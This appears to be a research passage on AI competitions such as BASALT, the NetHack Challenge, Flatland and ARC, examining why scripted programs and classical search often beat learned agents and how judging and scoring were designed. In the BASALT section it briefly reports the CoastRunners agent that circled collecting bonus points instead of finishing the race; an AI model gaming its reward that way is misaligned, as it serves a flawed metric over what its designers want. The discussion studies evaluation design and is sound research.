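The organisers of the 2022 BASALT contest tried several remedies, which *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. They recruited 65 judges through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and paid them just under $15,000 in total for 3,049 comparisons. To qualify, judges had to pass an eight-question test on Minecraft. While judging, they could consult example videos of good performances, with explanations of what made them good.

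Examples like these can make judges more consistent, but they also pass on the organisers' tastes. Entrants should see them too, so that they know the standard they will be judged by.

Each judge also had to explain the overall verdict in at least 100 characters. The explanations averaged about 200 characters, and some were specific, such as one saying that a player had built a house from the wrong type of block. Milani and colleagues took this as a sign that the judges generally understood the tasks. But they did not compare these verdicts with those of judges who gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether having to give reasons improved the voting. The requirement may still discourage careless judges, although a judge can now have a language model write the explanation.

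The evidence is better for asking separate questions about separate qualities. For the waterfall task, judges said whether each player had made a waterfall and ended the video looking at it, then compared the two players' efficiency, choice of location, picture and resemblance to a human. The answers showed that the winning team's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to that of human players but did much worse on location and picture, a difference that a single verdict would have hidden. The first two questions also direct a judge's attention to the mistake that the example agent might have caused.

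Adding up judges' answers to separate questions can create new loopholes. An agent that acts at random does little damage to a village, so it can score well on causing the least harm. Milani and colleagues recommend including such an agent as a check on the judges. It should do badly on everything else, and if it doesn't, the judges are probably not paying attention. In 2022 the random agent finished far below the human players. This check catches careless judging, but not a shared preference for something irrelevant.

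Organisers can also have experts re-judge a sample of the entries. The Loebner Prize provides some evidence that experts are harder to fool. Shieber reports that computer experts could easily tell the 1991 programs from the people. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse in 1995, when all the judges worked in or wrote about the computer industry. But the 1995 organisers had also lifted the restrictions on topics and trick questions, which may partly explain the worse results.

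Experts can be fooled too if they have no way to test an entry. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its transcripts could not distinguish it from real patients, because irrelevant and unresponsive answers are typical of paranoia. Similarly, a Minecraft expert who sees only the video can't tell whether an animal pen has a gap on the side the camera never showed. The expert would have to enter the saved game and walk around the pen.

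## Hand-written programs and classical search that beat learned agents

A team can also win because its hand-written program does the task better than the agents other teams trained, without any leak, gap in the scoring or misled judge. The organisers get a good entry, but it performs well because of what its programmers knew or because it uses a well-known search method.

### What a programmer can write down

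A script usually competes against an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent starts with more or less random actions, and training makes the actions that led to points more likely. A programmer who knows the task can skip most of this trial and error.

In NetHack, the dungeon game used in the 2021 contest that ranked agents by median score, throwing a dagger takes three key presses: "t", the letter that stands for the dagger, and a direction. An agent picking at random from the 113 actions the contest software accepted would make one particular throw about once in 1.4 million tries, whereas a programmer only has to write the three key presses into a function once.

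Some actions matter a great deal but come up very rarely. Praying can save a character that is starving or close to death, but praying again too soon can anger a god and kill the character. One team's agent, trained for fighting, prayed in only 0.1% of its moves. Such a rare move is easy for a trained agent to miss, but a programmer can write the rule into a script in a couple of lines.

A script can also keep exact records, such as a map of every level the character has left and the age of every corpse it might eat. A learned agent has to find out which details will matter thousands of moves later. Hambro and colleagues, who organised the contest, considered this an open problem for reinforcement learning, along with working out which earlier action led to a later success. They also found that all the best scripts contained large routines for particular goals, such as finding Minetown, a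 settlement inside the dungeon. Trained agents seldom discover such routines, because random key presses almost never complete one.

### The NetHack Challenge

Hambro and colleagues designed the contest as a competition between scripts and neural networks. They divided $20,000 among four tracks: the best agent overall, the best that made substantial use of a neural network, the best that used none, and the best from an academic laboratory or independent researchers. Teams submitted 631 entries over 144 days. Teams training an agent could start from either of two ready-made agents, whereas script authors started from scratch and often wrote many thousands of lines of code.

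Scripts took the top three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network track. The highest score by a script in a single game was about five times the highest by a neural entry.

Even the winner of the neural-network track, RAPH, was largely a script. Hand-written rules controlled when it explored, ate or managed equipment, and a trained network took over only when a monster was near. Fighting earns most of the points in NetHack, so the network may well have mattered, but measuring how much would require comparing RAPH with a version that used scripted fighting. The runner-up in that track, a team from the company Kakao Brain, trained its agent end to end. It used 16 GPUs and trained each network for 10 billion steps.

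AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt one another. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the combat strategy takes over, and if the character is badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the fight. In combat, the program considers 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that wards off many monsters. A formula scores each action, and the program takes the one with the highest score. The programmers based the damage calculations on NetHack's own code and data from the players' wiki.

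Other strategies contain knowledge that players pick up over years. The program uses shop prices to help identify unknown items. It solves Sokoban, a set of boulder-pushing puzzles, and checks for monsters before any push that could cut off the character's path. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none, it eats stored rations when it gets hungry. As a last resort, it prays when it is fainting, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

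These rules improved the results considerably, especially for weak characters, but the character fainted in 93% of games, perhaps partly because the program put off praying for so long. In nearly a third of games, the character died while unconscious from hunger.

A median of 5,300 points is only just above beginner level, while people who win the game average almost 7 million. The organisers had invited hard-coded programs and wanted the comparison, so AutoAscend's victory was not an unintended win. The separate tracks gave teams a reason to keep working on trained agents, and the best median in the neural-network track was nearly five times that of the organisers' 2020 baseline.

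### Training a network to copy the winner

The trained agents may have lost because they had to discover good play for themselves. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, removed much of this difficulty by letting networks copy AutoAscend. They recorded about 110,000 of its games, containing more than three billion moves, and changed the program so that it also logged which strategy had produced each move. Then they trained networks by behavioural cloning. Some networks learned to predict the strategy first and the move second, and some also practised by reinforcement learning:

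| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Simple network, copying moves | 658 |
| Simple network, copying strategies and moves | 931 |
| Network with a transformer, copying moves | 1,318 |
| Simple network, copying strategies and moves, then practising | 1,551 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 |

The best network scored less than a fifth as much as AutoAscend, the program it had copied. Scores levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of training games approached 100,000, and nearly doubling the size of the transformer network made it worse. In the simple network, adding the strategy labels raised the score by about 40%, while just enlarging part of the network did not help. This suggests that the key presses alone leave out something important about why AutoAscend made them. But the labels lowered the transformer network's score from 1,318 to 1,151.

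Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not close the gap, but they trained each network for only 48 hours on a single GPU. The networks also saw only the text on the screen, while AutoAscend had access to more detailed data from the game software. With more computing and better inputs, the networks might have done much better. However, they learned from AutoAscend's unusually consistent play, and few contests on learning from human feedback can offer entrants 100,000 demonstrations.

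### Planning trains and searching for programs

People who wrote NetHack scripts had to know a lot about good play. A search program can work with less of this knowledge, because it uses the rules to try possibilities until it finds a solution.

Swiss Federal Railways helped create Flatland, a simulation in which trains cross a grid of track to reach their stations. Trains break down at random, and they can't reverse, so two that meet head-on are stuck for the rest of the run. The railway wanted new ways to reschedule traffic after a disruption, and the first Flatland contest, in 2019, emphasized reinforcement learning. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the second contest, which had separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling.

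In each simulated network, an entry's score was essentially

s = 1 − (average journey time) / (time limit)

A train that never arrived was counted as taking the full time limit. If the limit is 400 steps, and two trains take 100 and 200 steps while a third gets stuck, the average is 233 and the score is 0.42. The final score was the sum of the scores on all the networks the entry could get through in eight hours.

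The winning entry came from operations research. It scored 297.5 and brought 98.6% of the trains to their stations. The best reinforcement learning entry scored 214.2 and brought 78.5%.

The winning team began with prioritised planning. The program puts the trains in order and finds each one the shortest route that doesn't collide with the routes already planned. For example, if train A will occupy a junction at step 50, train B has to wait or take another track. This method is fast, but trains late in the order may have to make long detours. The program therefore repeatedly picks a few trains, plans their routes again, and keeps the new routes if the total travel time falls. When a train breaks down, the program replans the routes of trains due to follow it through the same junctions. It also lets some trains set off before it plans routes for the rest, which helps to prevent congestion.

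A basic version, with prioritised planning and a simple way to avoid deadlock after breakdowns, scored 282.6, which was 68 points above the best reinforcement learning entry. All the later refinements together added only 15 more points.

A central planner has a large advantage in Flatland because a single deadlock can block many other trains, and the planner can avoid deadlocks by choosing all the routes together. In the best reinforcement learning entries, each train chose its own moves, mostly from a view of the track ahead. These teams also relied on hand-made rules. The most effective part of the entry that came fourth in its track of the contest was a set of traffic lights that let only one train at a time into a busy group of junctions.

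The 2020 organisers had invited both planning and reinforcement learning, so the planner's win was an ordinary one, although the series had begun with an emphasis on reinforcement learning. The railway loses nothing if a better schedule comes from an older method. It was interested in learning partly because exact rescheduling is too slow for a real network, and Flatland is much simpler than that. But the planner also handled the larger simulated networks better, so the contest gives no sign that reinforcement learning would overtake it at full scale.

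The first contest on Chollet's ARC puzzles, held on Kaggle in 2020, is a clearer case of an unintended win. The winner, who competed as icecuber, hand-wrote more than a hundred small grid operations, such as cropping or mirroring, and a program that tried chains of them. If a chain turned every example grid into the right result, the program applied it to the test grid.

With 100 operations, a fast search can try all 100 million chains of four, but not all 10 quadrillion chains of eight. The program could therefore solve only puzzles with a short solution in the operations its author had chosen, but it scored 20% on the private tasks, which was enough to win.

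Chollet and colleagues later found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search of this kind. They concluded that a large share of the tasks did little to measure general reasoning.

### Pokémon battles and scripts that train a network

A search program and a learned agent each won part of a 2025 contest described in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026). The organisers wanted to advance both reinforcement learning and language-model agents, and supplied trained agents and more than 20 million recorded battles. In the battling track, two players choose their moves at the same time, each with only partial information about the other's team. The track had two sets of rules, Gen 1 and Gen 9, named after generations of the Pokémon games. FoulPlay, a search program, won under the Gen 9 rules, beating a trained agent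 50–14 in the final. Under the Gen 1 rules, FoulPlay only just qualified, in eighth place, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning won.

FoulPlay uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates possible sequences of moves, rates the resulting positions with a custom formula, and spends more time on the sequences that look promising. Chance greatly increases the number of possibilities. An attack can do 16 different amounts of damage, with or without a critical hit, which makes 32 outcomes. If both players attack, one turn has 32 × 32 = 1,024 outcomes, and five turns have about 10¹⁵, even before counting the players' choices. FoulPlay groups the outcomes, mainly by whether they knock the target out. With two groups per attack, one turn would have four outcomes and five turns would have 4⁵ = 1,024. This lets the program look ten or more turns ahead along the most promising sequences.

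FoulPlay also infers hidden information. For instance, the damage an attack does gives evidence about the strengths of the Pokémon involved, which the program compares with versions that people commonly use. So although FoulPlay did not learn by playing, it depended on data from thousands of human players.

The contest's other track was a race to beat the first gym leader, an early major opponent in the game *Pokémon Emerald*. Junik Bae, competing as Heatz, won in 40 minutes and 13 seconds. A team that used reinforcement learning alone came second in 1:14:43, and average human players took 1:22:05.

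Bae called the winning method scripted policy distillation. First, a language model divides the journey into small goals and writes code to test whether the agent has reached each one. It then writes a script for each goal, runs it, and uses a log of the attempt to correct the script or the goal. Some of these scripts searched for the shortest path. Once the scripts work reliably, a neural network learns to copy them, then improves through reinforcement learning. During practice, a script at first chooses about one action in ten, and this share gradually falls to zero.

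The finished network was faster than the scripts, took shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and got through menus more quickly. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed to the win, but the scripts had solved one of its hardest problems, reaching a distant goal for the first time. Someone examining only the finished network would find no script in it. In a contest on learning from human feedback, a network like this could look as if it had learned from people when its demonstrations had come from a program.

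### Scripts written by language models

The AutoAscend team wrote and debugged its strategies by hand, while Bae had a language model do much of this work. Scripting therefore takes a team far less work than it used to. Organisers could once discourage it by setting many different tasks, because a team had to write new code for each.

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 170 tasks from 34 video games. A model with 27 billion parameters wrote a program for each task, examined recordings of the program's attempts, and revised it, with at most eight one-minute attempts per run. The programs had to interpret the screen image without help from the model during play. On average, they made 47.8% of the possible progress, compared with 30.9% for a small neural network that the team trained to play directly.

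That comparison favours the programs because it counted their best attempt, while the network had only one attempt, though a longer one. But on 20 of the 31 tasks where Qiu and colleagues compared them, the programs also beat the 27-billion-parameter model when it played directly. Training the small network further on a single game improved it only modestly. Contest organisers can therefore no longer rely on a large number of tasks, or a lack of structured data about the game, to defend against scripting.

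In NetHack, code helps language models too. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a library of 78 ready-made routines, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Average progress through the game nearly tripled, but only from 0.7% with single key presses to 2.0% with the routines. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, the strongest model in the test.

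Some newer models can write such routines for themselves. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six models play NetHack in rounds of ten games and revise their own notes and programs between rounds. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to 5,800. By the tenth round it had written 2,713 lines of tools, including a controller that blocked risky prayers. The other five models showed no reliable improvement. One of them had written three times as much code as Opus and scored far lower, so the amount of code doesn't explain the difference. The scores aren't comparable with AutoAscend's median, because every character was a Valkyrie, one of the easiest roles.

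On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game, also as a Valkyrie, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language-model agent. In January, Kenny had thought a win would require a person to build the perfect interface for the model, but GPT-6 Astra wrote all the software that connected it to the game, including helper programs for tedious parts of play. In November, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, reported that they had also won. The 2021 contest had compared scripts with learned agents, whereas GPT-6 Astra is a trained model that won with the help of code it wrote.

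### A failed technique or too narrow a task

When a script wins, organisers may conclude that the intended technique had a fair chance and failed, or that the task was too narrow to need it.

NetHack offers the best evidence that the technique failed. Every game has a new dungeon, the contest used every type of character, and teams that trained agents had a head start in software. Two years later, networks trained to copy billions of AutoAscend's moves were still far behind it. However, people writing scripts could use decades of advice from players, and Hambro and colleagues note that nobody knew a good way to give such advice to a reinforcement learning agent. The contest therefore compared learning from practice with the knowledge of a large community. That comparison is fair if the organisers want the best NetHack player, but it is weaker evidence of how a technique would do on a problem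 that nobody has studied.

These tasks were arguably too narrow, because their rules were fixed and known in advance. A programmer's knowledge of NetHack was still correct at the final. If the organisers had changed the monsters and items a week earlier, many of AutoAscend's rules might have failed, while teams could have retrained a learned agent. No contest described here made such a change.

Organisers can always call a task too narrow after their favoured technique has lost, so the claim needs independent evidence. Chollet and colleagues had some, because they could count the ARC tasks that brute-force search had solved. They could have gathered some of this evidence before the contest by running a simple search program on the tasks.

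Fixed rules can also help learned agents, because they make it possible to build a fast simulator in which an agent can practise millions of times. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine for the card game *Slay the Spire* that began with almost no knowledge of the game. It played 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer, then won 90 of 100 test games at a high difficulty level. This shows that learning can work very well on a narrow task. It doesn't show that learning beats scripting, because the engine combines a trained network with search and had no scripted rival. In the Pokémon contest, a change of rules changed which method won, so a single result is weak evidence about either technique in general.

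Most of these contests, including NetHack and Flatland, gave entrants an automatic score against which they could test every change. In a contest on learning from human feedback, someone who scripts a kitchen robot has no such score and must guess what the judges will like. This makes scripting harder, but perhaps not by much, because the programmer, like the judges, has a fair idea of what a tidy kitchen looks like. The organisers of the MineRL Diamond contests restricted hand-written behaviour, but BASALT, also set in Minecraft, allowed it, and some of its entrants combined scripts with trained parts.

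## BASALT: an open contest on learning from human feedback

The BASALT organisers allowed scripts because they expected them to lose on tasks chosen to favour learning from human feedback. They held the contest in 2021 and 2022, and both times the winning team wrote much of its agent's behaviour by hand.

### The argument for open rules

The organisers started from the problem that rewards are hard to write. In their 2021 contest proposal, Shah and colleagues gave the example of an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle collecting bonus points and never finished the race. They argued that a reward formula is only evidence of what its designer wants, and may be flawed or incomplete, but that the agent is trained as if the formula defined success. For a task like making a beautiful waterfall, they expected people to struggle to write a usable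 formula at all.

They also wanted a setting that revealed little about the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to play properly gets stuck or dies, so agents trained only to seek out new experiences, with no reward from the game, still score well. In Hopper, a standard test with a simulated hopping robot, researchers gave an agent the same reward whatever it did, and it still reached about a third of an expert's score, because most of the points came from not falling over. In Minecraft, people pursue so many different goals that surviving shows little about what an agent is supposed to do.

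The case for open rules then went as follows:

1. For some tasks, nobody can write a reward formula that captures what people want.
2. Scripting the right behaviour for those tasks takes more work than having an agent learn it from people.
3. Entrants who learn from human feedback will therefore do best, even if the rules allow everything else.

Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, explained in a newsletter in July 2021 that a contest on Atari games would have to ban hand-written rewards, whereas BASALT's tasks were fuzzy enough that the organisers could let entrants try writing them. The same reasoning ruled out automatic scoring, because entrants could have turned any scoring program into a reward.

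On an online forum that year, a commenter found the contest less interesting because it allowed hand-written rewards and rules of thumb. The commenter could imagine making a waterfall without machine learning, though only with a massive amount of work, and thought such solutions might do well on these tasks but fail on more complex ones. Shah replied that the organisers did not expect hand-written methods to do well unless somebody put in a very large amount of time. If rewards are hard to specify, it should be possible to set tasks on which people fail to specify them even when they are free to try.

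Shah was more worried about scripts than about rewards, and conceded that the tasks might be simple enough for scripts to work. But the organisers had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks for this reason. Shah predicted that scripts would not be enough for the rest, and that anyone determined enough to write good ones would finish sooner by building a system that learned from demonstrations. The commenter also suggested keeping the tasks secret from the designers. Shah rejected this because people who build real systems know what the systems are for.

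Shah was right to treat scripts as the greater threat, because a script only has to build one acceptable house. A reward formula for houses is harder to write, since it has to give a sensible rating to anything an agent might build, including structures nobody would think of.

### Tasks, limits and judging

Entrants submitted a separate agent for each of four tasks, which the organisers described in a few sentences of English. The time limits are those of the 2022 contest:

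| Task | Starting point | Goal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | Find a cave and stop inside it, without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountains, with a bucket of water | Make a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village, with fences and animal food | Build a pen beside a house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
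| BuildVillageHouse | A village, with building materials | Build a house in the local style, then give a brief tour of it | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so an agent's last view before it ended the attempt counted as its picture. Agents ended the attempt by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022.

Entrants could use only the Minecraft simulator data that the contest software gave them, chiefly the picture on the screen and the player's inventory. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the 2021 contest page on the platform that hosted BASALT, gives the distance to the nearest tree as an example of forbidden information. The ban also covered training, so a team could not have the game label thousands of images of trees to train a tree detector. The organisers banned such data because the real world doesn't provide it.

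Training for all four tasks together could take at most four days on a specified machine and use at most 10 hours of human feedback given during training. These limits kept the contest affordable to enter and to check, and prevented anyone from winning just by training the largest network. The organisers also deleted any file over 30 MB from the training code so that nobody could bring in a large dataset or a network trained elsewhere.

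In the retraining check at the end, the organisers read the leading teams' training code, ran it themselves, and compared the resulting agents with the submitted ones. Contractors were available to give live feedback, following the team's written instructions of at most ten pages. The organisers would disqualify a team if the retrained agent was significantly worse and the team had no good explanation. This check can expose a team that secretly trained on simulator data or used ten times the permitted computing. It has no effect on scripts, because rerunning the training code doesn't change them. The organisers didn't intend it to exclude scripts, since AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for 2022 expressly permitted domain knowledge such as "hardcoded rules to move the player around".

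Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and said which had done better. The organisers turned these verdicts into a TrueSkill rating for each agent on each task, and then put the ratings on a common scale. If x is a team's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings on that task, the team's score is

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

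The final score was the average over the four tasks. The 1 in the formula matters when every agent fails a task in much the same way. Their ratings are then almost equal and σ is tiny, so dividing by it would turn negligible differences into large ones. Dividing by at least 1 keeps the differences small, so a task nobody can do has little influence on who wins.

### 2021: a state machine and two imitators

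About 300 people registered for the first contest, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the scores. These are the top three and the behavioural cloning agent that the organisers supplied as a starting point:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Cloning baseline |
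|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS, a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, controlled its agent with a state machine, a program that switches between hand-defined stages when certain conditions hold. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) explain the design in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*. In the waterfall task, a network trained by behavioural cloning first walked the agent around the mountains. When an image classifier detected that the agent had reached a mountain top, a script made the agent stack blocks to raise the waterfall, look down and empty the bucket. The script then made the agent walk forward,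 turn round and throw the snowball.

To train the classifier, people labelled 81,888 images from the demonstrations according to whether they showed any of 12 things, such as a cave, animals or open ground. The agent also needed to know its position. The rules did not let it read this from the game, so a script estimated it by adding up the agent's movements, at 0.216 metres for every frame of walking. The estimate drifted whenever the agent was stuck against an obstacle. To build pens and houses, the agent replayed one person's actions from a demonstration.

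KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average over the other three tasks was −0.05, which would have put it fourth, not far above the cloning baseline.

To help determine which parts of the agent mattered, the team also had seven judges make 268 comparisons between four kinds of player: the full agent, a version that moved at random instead of using the cloned network, an agent trained only by behavioural cloning, and the people in the demonstrations. For best performance over all tasks, the TrueSkill ratings were 25.5 for the full agent, 24.2 with random movement, 20.3 for cloning alone and 32.6 for people, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9. The judges therefore could not reliably detect much benefit from learning to walk from demonstrations. But the version with random movement kept the trained classifier, so the experiment did not test how the scripts would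 perform without any learning.

On the waterfall task, the full agent beat the human players, some of whom had been unable or unwilling to do the task as described. It also seemed more human than the agent trained only to copy humans. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to a hand-written routine for getting out of water. KAIROS also won the contest's separate prize for the most human-like agent.

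The second-placed team, obsidian, relied entirely on imitation. Its method, Inverse Q-Learning, uses demonstrations to estimate the long-run value of each action, and so learns a reward and a way of acting at the same time. The agent practised in the game, but nobody labelled images or judged its attempts. The team gave its network a memory, which helped with swimming, where the agent has to repeat one action. With memory, the agent also learned to stay near its new waterfall and finish there. The organisers' baseline had no memory, so it could not tell a waterfall it had made from one that was already there. Apart from a few settings, obsidian used the same method for all four tasks, as the organisers had hoped teams would.

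NotYourRL came closest to the standard method of learning from comparisons, since it planned to train its agent with a reward model. But the team ran out of time to collect people's preferences, so it used a program to generate preferences by fixed rules instead. The rules ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random behaviour, and clips from late in an attempt above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent. The team suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained little information about the task. It dropped the reward model and submitted a network trained by imitation alone.

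None of the top teams used live human feedback. The organisers had suggested several ways to use it, such as having people compare the agent's attempts or point out the moment when it should have made a waterfall, but only about five teams did anything other than modify the baseline. Shah and colleagues think that entrants found it hard to judge whether a change had helped without a reward to measure it by. The public leaderboard had too few votes to be a substitute, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's.

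The order of the top three may also have been luck. Each rating on a single task had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so an average over four tasks would have a standard deviation of up to 0.35 if the errors are independent. First and third place were only 0.12 apart, while third and fourth were 0.50 apart. The judges called about 80% of the comparisons a draw, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a second round of judging could have put the top three in a different order. So a scripted state machine and two kinds of imitation did about equally well, and each was best at a different task.

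### 2022: scripts ahead, preference learning at the back

For the second contest, the organisers kept the four tasks but gave entrants VPT (Video PreTraining), a network that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft by imitating people. They invited entrants to fine-tune it (train it further) with human feedback. The new cloning baseline was VPT fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. The organisers also replaced the unreliable public leaderboard with a quick grade from 1 to 5, which they gave after watching one recording per submission.

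The number of submissions nearly doubled, to 504. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores, along with those of two expert players and an agent that pressed keys at random:

| Entry | Approach | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, image detectors and a fine-tuned VPT | 0.73 |
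| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar moments in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite | Behavioural cloning with some hand-written rules | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | VPT fine-tuned on demonstrations | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation combined with human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Reward model based on human preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent has to walk around, look for something and then do the job. The team used a fine-tuned VPT for walking around, and networks it had trained on about 26,000 labelled images to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled most of the rest. To build a house, for example, a script first checked whether the ground was flat by making a few moves and comparing the images before and after, and if necessary levelled it by digging or placing blocks. Further scripts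 then built the pillars, walls and door, using straight lines in the image to keep the agent facing the right way. GoUp had the highest score on every task except finding a cave, which requires the least building.

UniTeam's agent used VPT to find the moment in the demonstrations that most resembled its current situation, and copied what the person had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps. The third-placed team, voggite, gave extra weight in training to rare but important actions. It also wrote rules for what the agent should do after them, such as climbing down the mountain after pouring out the water.

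The rules addressed a weakness of the cloning baseline. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the contest, observes that the fine-tuned VPT agent takes in only a short stretch of recent images, so it can't carry out long plans. For example, once the images of it emptying its bucket fall outside that stretch, the agent has no information that would lead it to look for a good view.

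KAIROS returned without the state machine that had won in 2021. Its new entry combined Inverse Q-Learning with a reward model. People compared videos of the agent during training, and the team fitted the reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. KABasalt also aimed to train its agent on a reward model, but the team spent much of its effort getting incompatible software to run together. Both teams finished slightly below the baseline.

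These gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 are too small to conclude that human preferences made the agents worse. The teams also had only four days on a one-GPU machine to train for all four tasks, which is very little for a method whose agent improves by practising. Still, the two entries closest to what the organisers had in mind did no better than the free agent the organisers provided, and KAIROS fell from first place to ninth when it used the intended approach.

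Milani and colleagues use KAIROS to illustrate that entrants in contests on reinforcement learning or imitation can usually reach the top of the ranking "without meaningfully following the intent". Organisers can set strict rules, but then they have to check that everyone complies and keep explaining what is allowed. The BASALT organisers preferred to allow everything and award separate prizes for interesting research. In 2021 they gave NotYourRL $500 for creativity. In 2022 each of five advisers awarded $1,000 to a team after reading about its method and watching its agent. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS.

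The advisers generally favoured elegant, ambitious ideas, even if the scores were low. Their prizes gave teams some reason to attempt the intended technique, though first place alone was worth $7,000. But experts finding a technique promising doesn't establish whether it works. For future contests, Milani and colleagues recommend supplying a variety of working baselines, so entrants can see what the organisers are looking for and don't have to start by fixing software.

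### Which wins were unintended?

Whether the leading teams needed the intended technique depends on what counts as human feedback. The organisers used the term broadly, to include demonstrations. In that sense, obsidian, NotYourRL and UniTeam all succeeded in the intended way, because their agents would have had nothing to imitate without demonstrations. The same is true of most of voggite's entry. The organisers had not asked for reward models in particular, though anyone who expected the contest to advance them may be disappointed.

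KAIROS's win in 2021 and GoUp's in 2022 are harder to classify. Both teams trained networks on demonstrations, but mainly to walk around. Both also relied on people's labels, and Goecks and colleagues describe theirs as human feedback. But if such labels count, so do the diagnoses in a contest on recognising diseased leaves, and most of machine learning becomes learning from human feedback. The contest proposal contrasts learning from human feedback with training on "a labeled dataset with a predefined set of categories", which is a fair description of KAIROS's 12 labels and GoUp's detectors. The labels taught the agents to recognise what was in front of them, but the programmers decided what the agents should do about it, such as raising the waterfall and then stepping back for the picture.

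If the labels don't count, KAIROS's own experiment allows a rough estimate of how the team would have done without learning from feedback. On the waterfall task, its full agent rated 11.4 points above cloning alone and lost 3.4 of those points when it moved randomly. If its contest score on that task had fallen in the same proportion, from 2.81 to about 1.85, its average would have been about 0.43, still enough for third place. The estimate rests on few comparisons and ignores any losses on the other tasks, but it suggests KAIROS's win was unintended.

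The case is stronger for GoUp, though the team did no comparable experiment. GoUp won by 0.60, and about four-fifths of its total came from the waterfall and house tasks, where scripts were decisive. Only a control run could show how much the fine-tuned network contributed.

In the 2021 retrospective, Shah and colleagues explain that they could keep the rules relaxed because any method of solving the task would count as progress. Someone could argue from this that no win in BASALT was unintended. That would be sensible for a contest about Minecraft, but the same retrospective gives the goal as promoting research on agents that learn from human feedback. If a script for building houses counts as progress towards that goal, no result could have counted against the organisers' expectations.

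### From contest to benchmark

After two contests, the organisers turned BASALT into a permanent benchmark. Milani and colleagues published its dataset, BEDD, in 2023. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with 26 million images, each paired with the player's key presses and mouse movements. Players deliberately finished the task in about 95% of the attempts, instead of dying or running out of time. The dataset also includes the judges' verdicts from the 2022 contest.

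Researchers can therefore measure a new agent against 17 existing players, including GoUp and the two experts, without paying for the earlier judging again. The benchmark's rules are stricter than the contest's because agents may see only the screen image, but the rules don't forbid scripts. In the forum discussion, Shah had expected scripts to be less of a problem in a benchmark, because it would be embarrassing to publish a paper about rules written specially for four Minecraft tasks.

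Researchers still use the tasks. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tested a system called Mirror on them. Its main part is a large video model that learned from nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft recordings and then from people's attempts at each BASALT task. Given what the agent has just seen, the model generates a short video of what a competent player would see next. A smaller network has to find the actions that will make this happen. It begins by guessing, sees what its actions really do, and learns from that. It never sees which keys the human players pressed. After five hours of play, Mirror was at least level with GoUp on two of the four tasks:

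| Task | GoUp | UniTeam | Mirror | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 36% | 64% | 82% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 18% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages for the agents come from only 11 worlds per task, so 36% means four successes. Ryu and colleagues took the older agents' results from recordings of the 2022 entries. They also tested four newer Minecraft agents that take instructions, and none made a waterfall, pen or house either. When Mirror's smaller network also learned from human key presses, it found caves in 91% of worlds and made waterfalls in 45%, but it still did not build a pen or a house.

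### How the argument held up

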